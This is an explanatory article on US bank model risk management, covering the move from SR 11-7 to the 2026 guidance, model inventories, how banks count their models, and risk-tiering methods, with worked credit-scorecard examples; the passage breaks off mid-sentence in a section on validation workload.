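# Bank model risk management with large model inventories

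## Bank models, model risk and the US guidance of 2011 and 2026

Model risk management is the work a bank does to find out whether its quantitative models are right, and to limit the damage when they are not. Large banks use hundreds or thousands of these models to decide who gets a loan, value securities, detect fraud and work out how much capital to hold against losses. Three federal agencies supervise the practice in the United States: the Federal Reserve; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which is responsible for national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks.

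SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011, was the main US guidance on model risk for fifteen years. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2. Both documents are based on the idea that people who did not build a model should examine it, and should have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Banks' experience with that idea is also relevant to the newer problem of how people can keep checking models once software produces them automatically.

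### A model, by example

Suppose a bank wants to estimate the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default within a year. Its analysts take the records of past borrowers and fit an equation with two inputs: *u*, the share of existing credit limits that the applicant already uses, and *m*, the number of payments the applicant missed in the last two years. The result, with invented numbers, might be:

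z = −4 + 2.5u + 0.9m

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line converts any value of z to a number between 0 and 1. An applicant who uses 20% of the available credit and has missed no payments gets z = −3.5, or a default probability of about 3%. Another, who uses 80% and has missed one payment, gets z = −1.1, or about 25%. If the bank lends only when the probability is below 5%, it approves only the first applicant. Bankers call such a model a scorecard. Real scorecards have more inputs and usually convert the result into points.

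The Federal Reserve and the OCC, in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be expert judgments if the output was quantitative. The agencies divided a model into three components, all of which the scorecard has. The input component supplies data and assumptions, including the assumption that future borrowers will behave like past ones. The processing component is the equation. The reporting component turns "25%" into a decision the loan officer can make, such as refusing the loan or charging a higher interest rate. This division came from an earlier OCC bulletin. *Model Validation* (2000) warned that an error in any one component can make the whole output meaningless. For example, the equation could be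 correct but the screen could show the loan officer last month's figure.

In 2026 the agencies narrowed the definition of a model to "complex" methods and excluded simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no theory behind it. The scorecard is a model under both the 2011 and 2026 definitions.

### Wrong models and misused models

Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. In 2011 the US agencies treated model errors and misuse as separate sources of risk, because either can harm a bank on its own.

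A model can be wrong because of a mistake at any point from design to computer code. If the analysts' data file recorded a missing payment history as zero missed payments, applicants with no history would look like applicants with a clean record, and the bank would lend to too many of them. A model without such mistakes can still be misused. The scorecard may work well for the salaried customers whose records the analysts used, but poorly for students if the marketing department applies it to a new student loan. The Federal Reserve and OCC observed that banks do this deliberately when they apply an existing model to a new product, and inadvertently when markets or customers change but the model stays the same.

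At the time, regulators put more weight on misuse. In the news release announcing the guidance (OCC, 2011), Mark Levonian, then the OCC's senior deputy comptroller for economics, compared models to cars, saying that most accidents are the fault of the drivers. He thought many of the model problems of recent years came from improper use or weak internal governance. In an interview for American Banker's *OCC, Fed Set Stricter Guidelines for Risk Modeling*, he likened the idea that models simply "didn't work" to a proposal that everyone should walk because cars crash.

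American Banker's 2026 opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* gives a different account of the same years. In its account, the models themselves were at fault before the 2008 financial crisis because they underestimated how far losses would move together under extreme stress, and too few people inside the banks challenged them. The two accounts are closer than they look, because a model fitted to calm markets and then used in a panic counts as misused if its restriction to calm markets was written down, and as wrong otherwise. This is one reason supervisors care so much about written statements of a model's limits.

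It is harder to establish how common the harm was. In its 2000 bulletin, the OCC reported "several instances" in which decision makers had relied on erroneous estimates or read too much into a model's results, seriously harming profit and reputation. It said that in many more instances banks escaped large losses only by luck. It gave no names or amounts. The OCC also warned that someone could hide a trading loss or a breach of a risk limit by modestly changing the assumed volatility of interest rates. Such a change can shrink a bank's estimated exposure or raise the estimated value of a derivatives position. Senior managers would rarely notice, so someone outside the trading desk has to review changes to old models as well as new models.

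Risk also builds up across models. If the scorecard, the model that sets credit card limits and the model that forecasts losses all use the same faulty payment file, the error affects all three, and their results will seem to confirm each other. In both 2011 and 2026 the agencies advised banks to assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model.

The definition of the harm from model risk has narrowed slightly. The 2011 definition included damage to a bank's reputation, whereas the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) refers to adverse financial consequences. By then the agencies had stopped examining banks for reputational risk. The OCC stopped in March 2025, according to a note it added to its *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011), the bulletin to which it had attached the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve made a similar announcement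 that June.

### Developers, owners, validators and auditors

The developer of the scorecard, an analyst in or near the lending business, chooses the data and fits the equation. The model owner, perhaps the head of personal lending, is responsible for how the bank uses the model and how well it performs. Under the 2011 guidance, owners also had to ensure that their models were validated and approved, and to report new or changed models promptly.

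The validator did not build the scorecard and should have no stake in its approval. He or she might refit the equation on other borrowers, look for gaps in the data and ask whether two inputs are enough. The validator records any defect as a finding, which the owner must fix or mitigate by a set date. Internal auditors then check, without retesting the scorecard, that the validator did the work properly and on time, that the bank enforces any limits on the model's use, and that its register of models is accurate and complete.

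Bankers call this arrangement the three lines, or the three lines of defense. Owners, developers and users make up the first line, validators and other risk-control staff the second, and internal audit the third. In 2011 the agencies instead divided the roles among "ownership, controls, and compliance". But *Is Your Bank Ready for New Model Risk Guidance?* (Levonian, Kiritz and Ravitz, 2017) described the guidance as setting expectations for the three lines, and Levonian had signed the OCC's bulletin.

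The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted control staff in the second line to have formal authority to restrict the use of a model. These staff could allow a model to be used before its validation was finished, but only temporarily and subject to controls such as a deadline for completing the validation.

The agencies kept the division of labor in 2026 but described it more loosely. They replaced the term "model owner" with a general recommendation that banks make clear who is responsible for each activity in a model's life. The law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), considers the role now contemplated for internal audit "comparatively limited".

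### From OCC 2000-16 to the replacement of 2026

The OCC published guidance on credit scoring models in 1997. Its May 2000 bulletin, OCC 2000-16, applied to financial models generally and dealt mainly with validation. The three procedures it named were an independent review of the model's logic, a comparison with other models, and a comparison of predictions with later outcomes. The OCC considered it best practice for an independent unit or outside reviewer to document the tests and the reasons for believing a model valid before the model entered production. Internal audit was to verify that no model entered production without this step. Smaller banks without the staff for independent review could have senior managers approve the important models instead.

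The OCC also wrote that managing a bank's risks with unvalidated models was "potentially an unsafe and unsound practice". "Unsafe or unsound" is a legal term, and supervisors can act against such practices even if a bank has broken no specific rule. The phrase appeared again in 2026. Examiners also used the bulletin. An OCC official told a conference that the agency had responded to the growth of modeling by examining banks' validation processes, and that the bulletin set out its expectations.

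The much broader 2011 guidance replaced this bulletin. The OCC said validation remained at the core, but the agencies added the development, implementation and use of models, along with governance, which covered policies, the board's duties, records and the division of roles. The wider scope followed from the view that misuse was the larger problem. A validator who approves a scorecard in January cannot prevent its use on student loans in June unless somebody tracks where the bank uses it. New capital rules, based on the framework of the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, also contributed by giving banks reasons to model more of their risks.

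Regulators extended the guidance to more banks in stages. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), applied it to every banking organization the Federal Reserve supervised, in proportion to size and complexity and with no minimum size. The OCC extended it to federal savings associations in January 2012. The FDIC formally adopted it in June 2017. The FDIC's *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017) gave consistency across agencies as the reason and generally exempted institutions with under $1 billion in assets. Levonian and colleagues reported that the FDIC had already applied the guidance "for some time" to the larger and more complex banks it supervised.

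The first loosening of the 2011 guidance came on 6 October 2025, when the OCC issued Bulletin 2025-26, *Model Risk Management* (2025), for community banks, which it defines as those with up to $30 billion in assets. The OCC acknowledged that banks had treated the 2011 principles as requirements. The 2011 text had called it good practice to fully validate every model at "some fixed interval", which some took to mean every year, so small banks with simple models had run full annual validations. Some had also set up in-house modeling teams in case a vendor's model became unavailable, whether or not their risks justified the expense. The OCC stated that it did not require community banks to validate models annually. It also promised that examiners would not criticize a bank solely for how often or how broadly it validated, provided the bank had reasonably matched the work to its risks. The OCC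 called this a first step in a wider review.

Six months later, the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance and withdrew a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering. The OCC also rescinded its examiners' handbook on model risk and the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to organizations with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks with many complex models or unusual activities. It does not cover generative or agentic AI, but the agencies announced that they would ask the industry for information on both.

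The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies state in the 2026 guidance that it contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's web summary, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), states that non-compliance "alone" will not result in such criticism. The added word is consistent with a footnote in the guidance, where the agencies reserve the right to act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

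If an examiner finds a bank approving loans with an untested scorecard, the examiner cannot cite the bank for departing from SR 26-2. The examiner must argue that lending on an untested scorecard is unsafe or unsound in this bank's circumstances, or identify a law the bank has broken. That could be fair lending law or the capital rules. The capital rules are binding regulations that, as the Federal Reserve and OCC noted in 2011, contained explicit validation requirements for the banks subject to them.

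### How guidance came to work as a standard

The 2011 text was also nonbinding guidance. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) compares the two texts and finds that the older one did not acknowledge this. The agencies had instead tied its provisions to "supervisory expectations", which left banks to guess what would happen if they fell short. Even this law firm memo blurs the distinction, because it calls the 2011 guidance formally nonbinding but also says it "required" boards and senior managers to establish a bank-wide approach to model risk, where the agencies had written "should".

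Banks had good reason to read "should" in the guidance as "must". The OCC wrote in its 2011 news release that it expected all national banks to consider the guidance and modify their practices as necessary, and that its economists and mathematicians would work alongside examiners as they applied it. The Federal Reserve keeps full-time examiners at the largest institutions. A bank that sees its supervisor every week gains little by arguing that the supervisor's 21 pages of guidance on good practice are optional.

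Senator Thom Tillis asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and advises on behalf of Congress, whether SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and the Federal Reserve had not sent SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve told the GAO that such letters are not binding and only make supervisors' views transparent. *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (GAO, 2019) accepted that SR 11-7 was non-binding but held that it was still a rule, because the Act's definition is broad enough to include guidelines and statements of policy. The Act exempts internal agency procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders, but the GAO found that SR 11-7 had a substantial impact on banks because it could lead them to change how they ran their core business activities.

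The GAO decided that Congress should have had the chance to review the guidance, and nothing in its reasoning made the guidance's recommendations mandatory. Some later commentary overstates the opinion. The American Banker piece, for example, cites it as showing that the guidance carried "full supervisory expectation regardless of its label". The opinion does support the practical claim that banks could be expected to reorganize their work around a text that nobody could enforce directly.

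The 2026 disclaimer changed the law little. The agencies' regulations already contained a general statement on the role of supervisory guidance, which the 2026 text cites. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the 2021 statement on money-laundering models had also described the 2011 guidance as nonbinding. But the agencies now make the point, along with a promise about criticism, on the second page of the document that bankers and examiners actually use.

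### Relief or a lost lever

The agencies and the banks' lobbyists regard the replacement as overdue relief. The OCC (2026) presented it as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden" and to focus examinations on risk. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade association, had called for the repeal of SR 11-7 in April 2025. Sullivan & Cromwell expects compliance costs to fall and banks to shift reviewers' time toward the models that matter. The best evidence for this view is the OCC's account of small banks that validated simple models every year because they thought they had to. In giving it, the supervisor admitted that its own text had led to work of little value. But the OCC did not say how many banks did this, and it had already addressed their complaint in October 2025. Its account also does not show whether large banks wasted effort on the same scale.

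Many heads of bank model risk departments disagreed with BPI and wanted to keep the old guidance. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* that they wanted supervision and audit of models to stay consistent. After the guidance changed, Risk.net's *Hopes, fears and ‘mass confusion’* quoted a model risk executive as saying, in effect, that nobody knew what to do, but it also reported that banks welcomed the chance to prioritize their reviews.

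Bank employees may defend a supervisory burden on their own employer because it lets them invoke the supervisor's authority in disagreements with more powerful colleagues. In the case of the scorecard, suppose the head of personal lending plans a launch on Monday, and on Friday the validator discovers that the data file treats missing histories as clean ones. Under the 2011 guidance, the validator could cite a passage saying that staff doing this work should have "explicit authority to challenge developers and users" and to take their findings higher. Another passage advised that a model with significant deficiencies should stay out of use, or run only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were resolved. An examiner might also ask later what had happened.

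Orrick lists that passage on authority among the things the 2026 guidance dropped, along with the detailed treatment of separate reporting lines and pay. A validator can still cite the bank's own policy, but management can rewrite it. The agencies kept the principle of effective challenge, meaning criticism from competent, objective people with enough influence to get a model changed. But the head of lending can now reply that departing from this principle will draw no criticism from the agencies.

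Neither camp has documented in these exchanges how often validators needed the guidance as leverage, or how often they used it on trivial matters. Model risk executives have an interest in guidance that supported their budgets and standing, just as the lobbyists have an interest in lower costs. The argument about leverage is still the more specific of the two, because it identifies which sentences were removed and who relied on them. Its weak point is that a large bank's policies, committees and habits did not disappear on 17 April, and Sullivan & Cromwell advises banks to keep protections in proportion to their risks.

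The reach of the 2026 footnote now depends largely on how readily examiners will call poor model management unsafe or unsound. In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the regulators to scrap other recent policies that raise the bar for issuing and escalating criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The complaint concerned risks from AI rather than scorecards, but the same examiners apply the same bar to both, so a higher bar means the footnote will reach fewer untested models.

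## The model inventory: what counts as a model and how many there are

Banks keep a register of their models, called the model inventory. A calculation that is not listed there will probably never get an independent review, because a bank cannot send a model to a validator until somebody has noticed that it exists.

### Finding models and registering them

The scorecard for personal loans is easy to register because its developers know they are building a model. Other models are harder to identify because their developers think of them as spreadsheets. For example, an analyst in the treasury department, which manages the bank's own funding, might make a spreadsheet to estimate how much money depositors will withdraw if interest rates rise, and two years later the bank might be using it to decide how much cash to hold.

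Banks usually find such models by asking staff. ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, found in its annual survey that 62% of institutions canvass the whole enterprise once a year to identify new models and verify the inventory. A bank can also have each department head sign an attestation that the department's list is complete. But an analyst who does not regard the spreadsheet as a model will honestly report none, and a model built just after one canvass can run for most of a year before the next.

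Moody's reports in *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking* that many banks are replacing these periodic exercises with continuous discovery, often using central software that tracks changes in a model's use and ownership. In *What is SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management?*, the software vendor CIMCON describes its scheduled scans, which look for models in Excel files and Python or R code. A scan does not depend on anyone's memory, but a person still has to decide which of the files it finds are models.

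That person compares each candidate with the bank's definition. Candidates that don't meet it may go on a separate list of "non-model tools". When ProSight asked what distinguishes these tools, 72% of respondents cited calculations or logic used for business purposes, 68% said they produce no estimates or forecasts, and 49% said they contain no assumptions. The model risk policy now also covers these tools at 60% of institutions, up from 38% a year earlier.

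A candidate that qualifies as a model gets an entry in the inventory, ideally before anyone relies on it. The 2011 guidance called for the inventory to include models under development, in use and recently retired, but in 2026 the agencies mentioned only the first two. A retired scorecard still matters because loans approved with it stay on the bank's books for years, and another model may still use its old output.

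Banks' model inventories are far from complete. The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa for *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025). Three in four said their inventory held at least 75% of their models, the same proportion as two years earlier. Yet 90% agreed that their inventory kept all the information about "the entire model landscape" in one place. Some of the banks that agreed must have been missing more than a quarter of their models, or not have known how many were missing. The coverage figures are also partly guesses, because banks cannot count models they have not found.

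### What an entry records

The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested the contents of an entry in 2011. Here are their fields, filled in with invented details for the scorecard:

| Field | Entry for the scorecard |
|---|---|
| Purpose and products | Estimate one-year default risk on personal loans |
| Actual or expected use | Approve or refuse about 40,000 applications a year |
| Restrictions on use | Salaried applicants only |
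| Type and source of inputs | Credit limit use and missed payments, from the payment file |
| Underlying components, including other models | None |
| Outputs and their intended use | Default probability, for loan officers and the loss forecast |
| Condition and last update | Working properly; refitted in March |
| Exceptions to policy | In use before validation is complete, until 30 June |
| People responsible | Names of the developer and the validator |
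| Validation dates | None completed; first due 30 June |
| Period for which it should remain valid | Two years |

The restriction in the third row gives someone grounds to object if the marketing department tries to use the scorecard on students. The exceptions row records that the bank is making an exception to its own rule and when that exception ends. The rows on inputs, components and outputs link the entry to other entries.

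The agencies also wanted one named party to keep a firm-wide inventory, even if each line of business kept its own. In practice, large banks record much more than the table shows. Deloitte found an average of 63 data fields per model at large banks, 48 at medium-sized ones and 30 at small ones. About a quarter of the banks still used Excel as their model risk software in 2025.

The 2026 guidance replaces this list with one general recommendation. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe keeping an inventory as "common industry practice" and say that an effective one has enough information for the bank to understand its model risks, individually and in aggregate. A bank could now drop the exceptions row and still follow the guidance.

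### The two definitions applied to three cases

In 2026, the agencies added the word "complex" to the definition of a model but did not say how complex a method has to be. They removed "mathematical" from the list of theories a model might apply, along with the words "techniques, and assumptions". They also dropped the sentence that had expressly included methods based on expert judgment. Such methods may still count as models, because the new guidance includes advice on testing models that rely heavily on judgment.

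The treasury analyst's spreadsheet might assume that 5% of deposits leave for every percentage point that interest rates rise. For a bank with $2 billion of deposits and a two-point rise, it would estimate an outflow of $200 million. Under the 2011 wording this was a model, since it applied an assumption to data and produced an estimate. The 2026 definition excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets", and this calculation is a multiplication, so the bank could remove it from the register. A validator could object that the 5% is an economic theory about how depositors behave, and that it is the part of the calculation most likely to fail in a panic. Whether a calculation is a model doesn't depend on its file format, so the scorecard's equation is as much a model in a spreadsheet as in Python.

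A rules engine is software that follows fixed if-then instructions. For example, it might block any card payment above $5,000 from a country where the customer has never shopped. The agencies now exclude rules engines from the definition of a model if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies their design or use. The exclusion applies if a manager chose $5,000 because it was a round number. It does not apply if analysts chose $5,000 by studying which threshold had caught the most fraud with the fewest false alarms. Even then, the bank could argue, as it could have in 2011, that "block" is not a quantitative estimate. Two banks can therefore run identical software and classify it differently. To classify it correctly, a bank has to find out how the threshold was chosen, perhaps years after the person who chose it left.

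The third case is a credit score bought from an outside company. It is a model under both definitions, and the agencies applied their principles to vendors' products in both years. Vendors often treat their code, data and methods as proprietary, so with less familiar products the bank may have to take the vendor's word on whether the product is a statistical model or a table of rules. This affects most banks, since 88% of institutions in ProSight's survey outsourced some part of the model life cycle.

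A hypothetical bank has 1,000 registered models: 250 simple spreadsheets, 150 rules engines and 600 statistical models. Under the 2026 definition, the same tools could produce an inventory of anywhere from 600 to 1,000 entries, depending on how many of the spreadsheets and rules engines the bank counts as models. The bank is still supposed to control any tools it removes, because the agencies expect its general risk management to cover tools outside the guidance.

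In Britain, by contrast, model inventories have grown. According to McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, the formal definition of a model in the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 led banks to bring more models into scope. At a bank with offices in London and New York, the same spreadsheet may count as a model in one office but not the other.

### When one model counts as several

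The count also depends on where one model ends and the next begins. In 2011 the agencies advised that if a variation of a model warranted its own validation, banks should list it as a separate model and cross-reference it with the other variations.

If the bank refits the scorecard on student borrowers, the new equation has different coefficients, so a validator has to test it afresh and the bank has two models. If 12 branches use the original equation on the same kind of customer, the bank still has only one model. A branch that lends at default probabilities up to 8% instead of 5% is a less clear case. The equation's predictions need no new test, but somebody should check whether the looser limit makes sense, and the bank has to decide whether that check counts as a validation.

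This rule made the size of the inventory a rough measure of how much checking was needed. The cross-references were also useful, because an error in the student version might be in the original too. The agencies left the rule out of the inventory passage in 2026.

Banks counted models differently even while the rule was in force. Deloitte warned in *Preparing for a growing model landscape in a fast-changing world* (2023) that one bank may count a whole credit rating system as a model while another counts each default model within it. A rating system with separate default models for 12 countries would be one inventory entry at the first bank and 12 at the second.

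### How many models banks have

Risk.net's *Model Risk Benchmarking*, a 2026 study of 44 banks, reports inventory sizes in bands, from 25–74 models at some banks to 2,500–4,999 at one US global systemically important bank. *Model risk managers see growing regulatory divergence* reports the banks' mixed reception of the April change to US guidance, so Risk.net was still gathering views after that change. The counts may therefore reflect the new definition of a model at some US banks and the old one at others.

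Moody's article draws on a separate survey of 79 model risk leaders, which Risk.net conducted with Moody's in January and February 2026. The trade association RMA (2024) surveyed 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at North American banks of all sizes. Deloitte conducted its two surveys between July and September, one in 2023 and the other in 2025. It calls a bank small if its balance sheet is below €30 billion and large if above €100 billion.

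| Survey | Respondents | Models per bank |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, 2023 | 85 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa | Averages of 67 (small), 147 (medium) and 299 (large), without outliers |
| RMA, 2024 | 100 risk leaders, mostly in North America | Mean of 175 |
| Deloitte, 2025 | 87 banks in the same regions | Averages of 58, 132 and 365, without outliers |
| Moody's, early 2026 | 79 model risk leaders | Many under 50; over 1,000 at about a fifth of commercial banks |
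| *Model Risk Benchmarking*, 2026 | 44 banks | From 25–74 to 2,500–4,999 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the mix of banks. RMA noted that the biggest banks pull its mean upward. Nine banks with 60 models each and one with 1,210 would also have a mean of 175, even though none of them has close to 175 models.

Deloitte avoided this problem by excluding outliers, but among large banks the outliers hold most of the models. In 2025 it excluded six large banks with inventories of between 1,205 and 3,774 models. Those six had 14,029 models in total. The other 25 or so large banks averaged 365 each, or about 9,100 in total. Including the six, the average large bank had about 750 models, twice the published average.

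A bank's size does not fully explain the size of its inventory. Risk.net's band for the smallest inventories included "the odd superregional", meaning one of the biggest US regional banks. Such a bank must lend, set reserves and look for fraud in many of the same ways as its competitors, so its inventory is probably short partly because it defines models strictly or counts several as one. Banks also differ in which kinds of models they include. Just under half of the banks in Deloitte's 2025 survey included financial crime models, and many that used marketing or personnel models left those out.

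Most respondents were in charge of model risk or other risk functions. They could report the models in their registers, but at many banks the register lists considerably fewer models than the bank uses.

### Growth and the staff to check it

Every bank in Moody's survey reported having more models than two years earlier. The increase exceeded 50% at 9% of retail banks, 16% of commercial banks and 17% of investment banks. These percentages come from small groups; if a third of the 79 respondents worked at investment banks, 17% of them would be four or five people.

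In Deloitte's figures, by contrast, the average inventory shrank between 2023 and 2025 by 13% at small banks and 10% at medium-sized ones, and grew by 22% at large ones, although Deloitte's summary says that numbers had stabilized at banks of every size. The six largest inventories totaled 13,912 models in 2023 and 14,029 in 2025, though they may not belong to the same six banks. Although Moody's sells software for managing models, its survey is better evidence that the typical inventory is growing, because it asked each bank about its own past, while Deloitte compared two samples that only partly matched.

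A bank's model inventory can grow without the bank doing more modeling. McKinsey's *Scaling analytics across financial services* put the growth of US banks' inventories at about 31% since 2021. Executives at 27 North American banks surveyed by McKinsey in 2022 attributed the growth to mergers, a wider scope for model risk management and major redevelopment projects. A merger adds models to one bank's inventory without adding any to the banking system. A wider scope brings in calculations that the bank was already using, and Deloitte also thought that inventories had grown as banks found models they had not known about. Whether a model is new or newly discovered makes little difference to the validation department, which has to validate it either way.

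Development teams have grown faster than the teams that check their work. Deloitte found in 2023 that the average number of staff developing models had risen by half since 2021, while the number validating them had barely changed. Its possible explanations included that validation had become more efficient or had stayed focused on the models regulators asked about. By 2025, just over half of large banks had more than 100 developers, but 84% had fewer than 100 validators.

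Banks with more than $250 billion in assets in RMA's survey had an average of 115 model validators and wanted 18 more. With 2,500 models, such a bank would have about 22 models per validator. ProSight found banks of all sizes short of staff in 2026, and Risk.net's study describes a growing AI workload with flat resources. Its article *From gatekeeper to coach* also mentions cuts. The stated shortfalls are weaker evidence than the headcounts because department heads rarely report having too many staff.

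McKinsey's more recent survey of banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa found that the number of validations had risen by more than 10% in a year, and about 80% of the banks expected more models to need validation the following year. If validations grow by 10% a year, their number doubles in just over seven years. A department with the same staff would then have to halve the time it spends on each validation, automate part of the work or leave some models unvalidated. Banks told Risk.net that they were already spending scarce resources on models of limited importance (*Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*).

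### One forecast, several models

Neither the length of the inventory nor the number of validators shows how far a single error can spread. Suppose a bank's economists forecast house prices, and other departments build on the forecast:

```
house-price forecast
  |
  |--> mortgage default model ----+
  |                               |--> loan-loss reserve --> capital plan
  |--> loss-severity model -------+
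  |
  |--> credit limits on home-equity loans
```

The default model estimates how many mortgage borrowers will stop paying. The loss-severity model estimates what share of the loan the bank loses when a borrower stops paying and the bank sells the house. Both estimates depend on house prices. The bank multiplies the two estimates by the amount it has lent to get its expected loss, and sets aside money to cover it.

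For a bank with $1 billion of mortgages and a forecast of flat house prices, the models might predict a default rate of 2% and a severity of 20%, for an expected loss of $4 million. Prices then fall by 10%, the default rate is 3% and the severity is 30%, so the loss is $9 million. Each estimate was too low by a third, but the $4 million reserve covers less than half of the loss. The capital plan starts from the same reserve. The bank has also been offering generous home-equity loans because of the same forecast, which increased its exposure to house prices.

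A validator who tests the default model may find nothing wrong with it, since 2% could be the right answer if prices stay flat. The same is true of the severity model. To see the danger, someone has to look at the forecast and everything that depends on it.

The size of the effect depends on how closely the models' errors move together. If *n* models each have a typical error of *s*, and *r* is the correlation between any two errors, the typical error of their total is

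*s* × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*)

Here "typical error" means the standard deviation, and *r* is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always move together. Four models with typical errors of $1 million each have a combined typical error of $2 million if the errors are unrelated, because they partly cancel out. If all four errors come from one house-price forecast and move together, it is $4 million.

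The agencies prescribe no such formula for aggregate risk, but they name dependencies among models as one source of it, alongside shared assumptions, data and methods. The register helps a bank trace these dependencies if the entries are good. A risk manager can search for every model that lists the house-price forecast as an input, then for every model that uses one of those models as an input, and so on down to the capital plan. The search has to cover the whole bank, because the economists may not know the people who set home-equity limits. It is harder when a bank keeps several registers, as many now do for AI systems.

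A search for models that depend on the house-price forecast can also fail because of how the bank defines a model. Suppose a spreadsheet subtracts two percentage points from the forecast for rural areas before the default model uses it. In May 2026 the bank removes the spreadsheet from the inventory because it only does simple arithmetic. The default model's entry still lists the spreadsheet as its input, but the spreadsheet no longer has its own entry, so the search misses the default model.

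## Sorting models into risk tiers and rationing review

A bank with thousands of registered models cannot examine all of them closely, so it sorts them into risk tiers. Tier 1 holds the models that could do the most harm, and validators check those most thoroughly and most often. Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian report in *Model risk tiering* that nearly all financial firms use several tiers instead of ranking models one by one. They base this on their experience as consultants, bank supervisors and heads of model risk units. A full ranking would imply more precision than firms have in assessing model risk.

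### From scores to a tier

The bank first scores materiality, or how much depends on the model. In 2026, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies split materiality into exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, which a bank can often measure by portfolio size. Purpose is what the model is used for, and uses such as meeting a regulatory requirement or managing financial risk generally make a model riskier. The bank then scores inherent risk, or how likely the model is to be wrong given its complexity, assumptions and data.

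Suppose a bank scores each factor from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk). It needs to assign risk tiers to the scorecard for personal loans and a machine-learning model that picks which customers get an email about savings accounts. The scores are invented.

| Factor | Loan scorecard | Email model |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 3: $300 million of loans | 1: the cost of a mailing |
| Purpose | 5: approves or refuses credit | 1: chooses who gets an email |
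| Complexity | 1: one equation, two inputs | 5: hundreds of decision trees |
| Assumptions | 2: new borrowers resemble old ones | 3: past clicks predict new deposits |
| Data | 3: some payment histories missing | 3: patchy browsing records |

The scorecard is simple but important. The email model is complicated, but if it is wrong, some customers delete an email.

Most tiering tools add up points, and Kiritz and colleagues found this approach more common than decision trees. With equal weights, the scorecard averages 2.8 and the email model 2.6. If Tier 1 starts at 3.5 and Tier 2 at 2.5, both models fall in Tier 2 and get the same treatment. The scorecard has a 5 for purpose, but its simple equation pulls the average down. Putting more weight on materiality, with 35% each on exposure and purpose and 10% on each of the other factors, lowers the email model to 1.8 and Tier 3 but raises the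 scorecard only to 3.4, still short of Tier 1.

A matrix keeps materiality and inherent risk apart. In this one, the bank takes the highest score in each group and treats 1–2 as low, 3 as medium and 4–5 as high:

| | Low inherent risk | Medium inherent risk | High inherent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High materiality** | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| **Medium materiality** | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
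| **Low materiality** | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |

The scorecard now goes into Tier 1, with high materiality and medium inherent risk, and the email model goes into Tier 3. The matrix works here because the bank took the highest score in each group. If it averaged exposure and purpose first, a model with a 1 and a 5 would get a materiality of 3, and the average would again hide the extreme score.

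The scoring table in ProSight's *Model Risk Framework for Medium-Sized and Small Banks* (2025) has ten factors, each scored from 0 to 5. Four concern materiality and six concern inherent risk, though ProSight names these groups differently. Each bank decides how to convert points into tiers. If a bank simply added the scores, a model with zero for materiality and the maximum for inherent risk would score 30 out of 50, ranking above a model with maximum materiality and no other weakness, which would score 20. ProSight's decision tree is less prone to this problem because it starts with whether the bank uses the model for critical decisions or financial reporting.

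After scoring a model, the bank can override the result. ProSight's table allows a discretionary adjustment of minus 5, zero or plus 5 points. Suppose a compliance officer notices that the email model rarely offers the best savings rate to older customers. None of the five factors covers that, so the bank moves the model up to Tier 2. It records who approved the change and why, because without a written reason nobody could later tell whether the override was sound or a favor to the model's owner.

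Judgment also shapes the scores. Kiritz and colleagues concluded that tiering tools mainly make judgment more systematic and do not measure risk directly. Banks set the weights and cutoffs largely by judgment, and their method often depends on whether they had already assigned models to tiers. If a bank adjusts the weights until the tool reproduces its old tiers, the tool only automates the bank's earlier judgments.

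The same model can belong in different tiers at different banks. ProSight describes two banks that use the same vendor's model for consumer loans. Bank A lets the model decide automatically, and a credit officer reviews only borderline refusals. At Bank B, an officer considers ten equally weighted factors for each application, including the model's output. The model is just as likely to be wrong at Bank B, but its errors do less damage there.

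Some banks also lower a model's rating to reflect controls such as data checks and performance monitoring. ProSight calls the remaining risk residual risk. Lowering ratings this way can become circular if frequent checks move a model to a lower tier and the bank then checks it less often because of that tier. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) avoids this problem in *Model risk management principles for banks* by defining inherent risk as the risk before any mitigating action.

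### The hours behind each tier

Each tier comes with a depth and a frequency of validation. The workload for the whole inventory is the sum, over the tiers, of

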